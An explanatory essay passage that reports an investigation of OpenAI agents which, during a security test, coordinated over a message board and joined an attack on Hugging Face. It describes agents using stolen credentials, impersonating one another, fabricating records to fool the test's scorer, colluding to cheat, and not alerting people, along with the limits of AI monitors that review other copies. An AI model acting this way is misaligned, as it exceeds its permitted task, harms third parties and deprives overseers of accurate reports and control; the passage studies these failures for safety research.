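In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

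Most agents that learned of the attack joined it. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on their message board at the time soon took part. Many wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that these concerns rarely changed the agents' behaviour.

They found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. In a separate case, an agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan. This is the clearest example of one agent restraining another, and a message was enough because the first agent had asked before acting.

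No agent reported the others to people. An automated search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered raising the alarm. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. One agent that saw a leaked key asked the other agents, not people, to contain the problem.

The agents did enforce rules about their own shared work. An agent could place a hold on a shared resource or veto another's plan, and after some agents impersonated others, at least 19 began using digital signatures. The rules did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan, and others ignored holds.

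This difference fits Frank's models, where members police competition that lowers the group's output. Here, the output was a way to cheat on the test. Interference with shared resources threatened that effort, while the agents expected the attack to help it. Harm to Hugging Face did not reduce anything the group shared, so the models give no reason to expect agents to police it, even in a group that restrains its members effectively.

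Wijk and colleagues saw little free riding. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. This resembles the self-restraint of a clone, and about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model. But some of the agents that ended their runs believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Others gave in to pressure. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay it by two hours. It seems to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

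Another group of agents cooperated to cheat. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and pooled answers to a research task. The researchers behind the site believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see only the agents' public messages, so they have less evidence about why the agents cooperated.

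### What it takes to check

The investigation also gives a rough idea of how much checking can cost. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. That would be 1 per cent of an agent's own cost if each run cost about $30,000. Routine checks should cost much less, since the researchers also had to reconstruct the whole incident and sort through more than a million message board entries.

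The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false records that agents had created. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents mostly tried to fool the test's automated scorer, and the researchers found little reasoning about deceiving people.

To read so much material, the researchers relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". Copies that check other copies may share the faults they are looking for. In the formulas, shared faults make each unit of policing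 less effective, as hiding does.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the period around the attack. The main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so it shows how agents behaved once they had joined the group, but not how many others stopped or looked for a person to tell before reaching the board.

### Training instead of selection

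OpenAI trained the main model behind these agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights towards behaviour that scores well. The agents did not inherit their behaviour from ancestors that had left more copies. OpenAI kept agents apart in most training and evaluation settings, but in some it let them communicate and delegate work to each other. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers. An agent trained this way may help others even if doing so would leave it with fewer descendants.

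The absence of reporting is just as hard to interpret. Training may not have rewarded agents for alerting people, or the test may have given them no obvious way to do so. Neither possibility shows that selection would eliminate agents that report others.

The incident shows that agents can create rules, object to each other's plans and copy useful conventions within days, without any change to their weights. This is evidence about whether policing is possible and how much effort it takes. Whether policing would evolve depends on how many copies policed and unpoliced groups leave, and OpenAI's agents left no copies that inherited what they had done.
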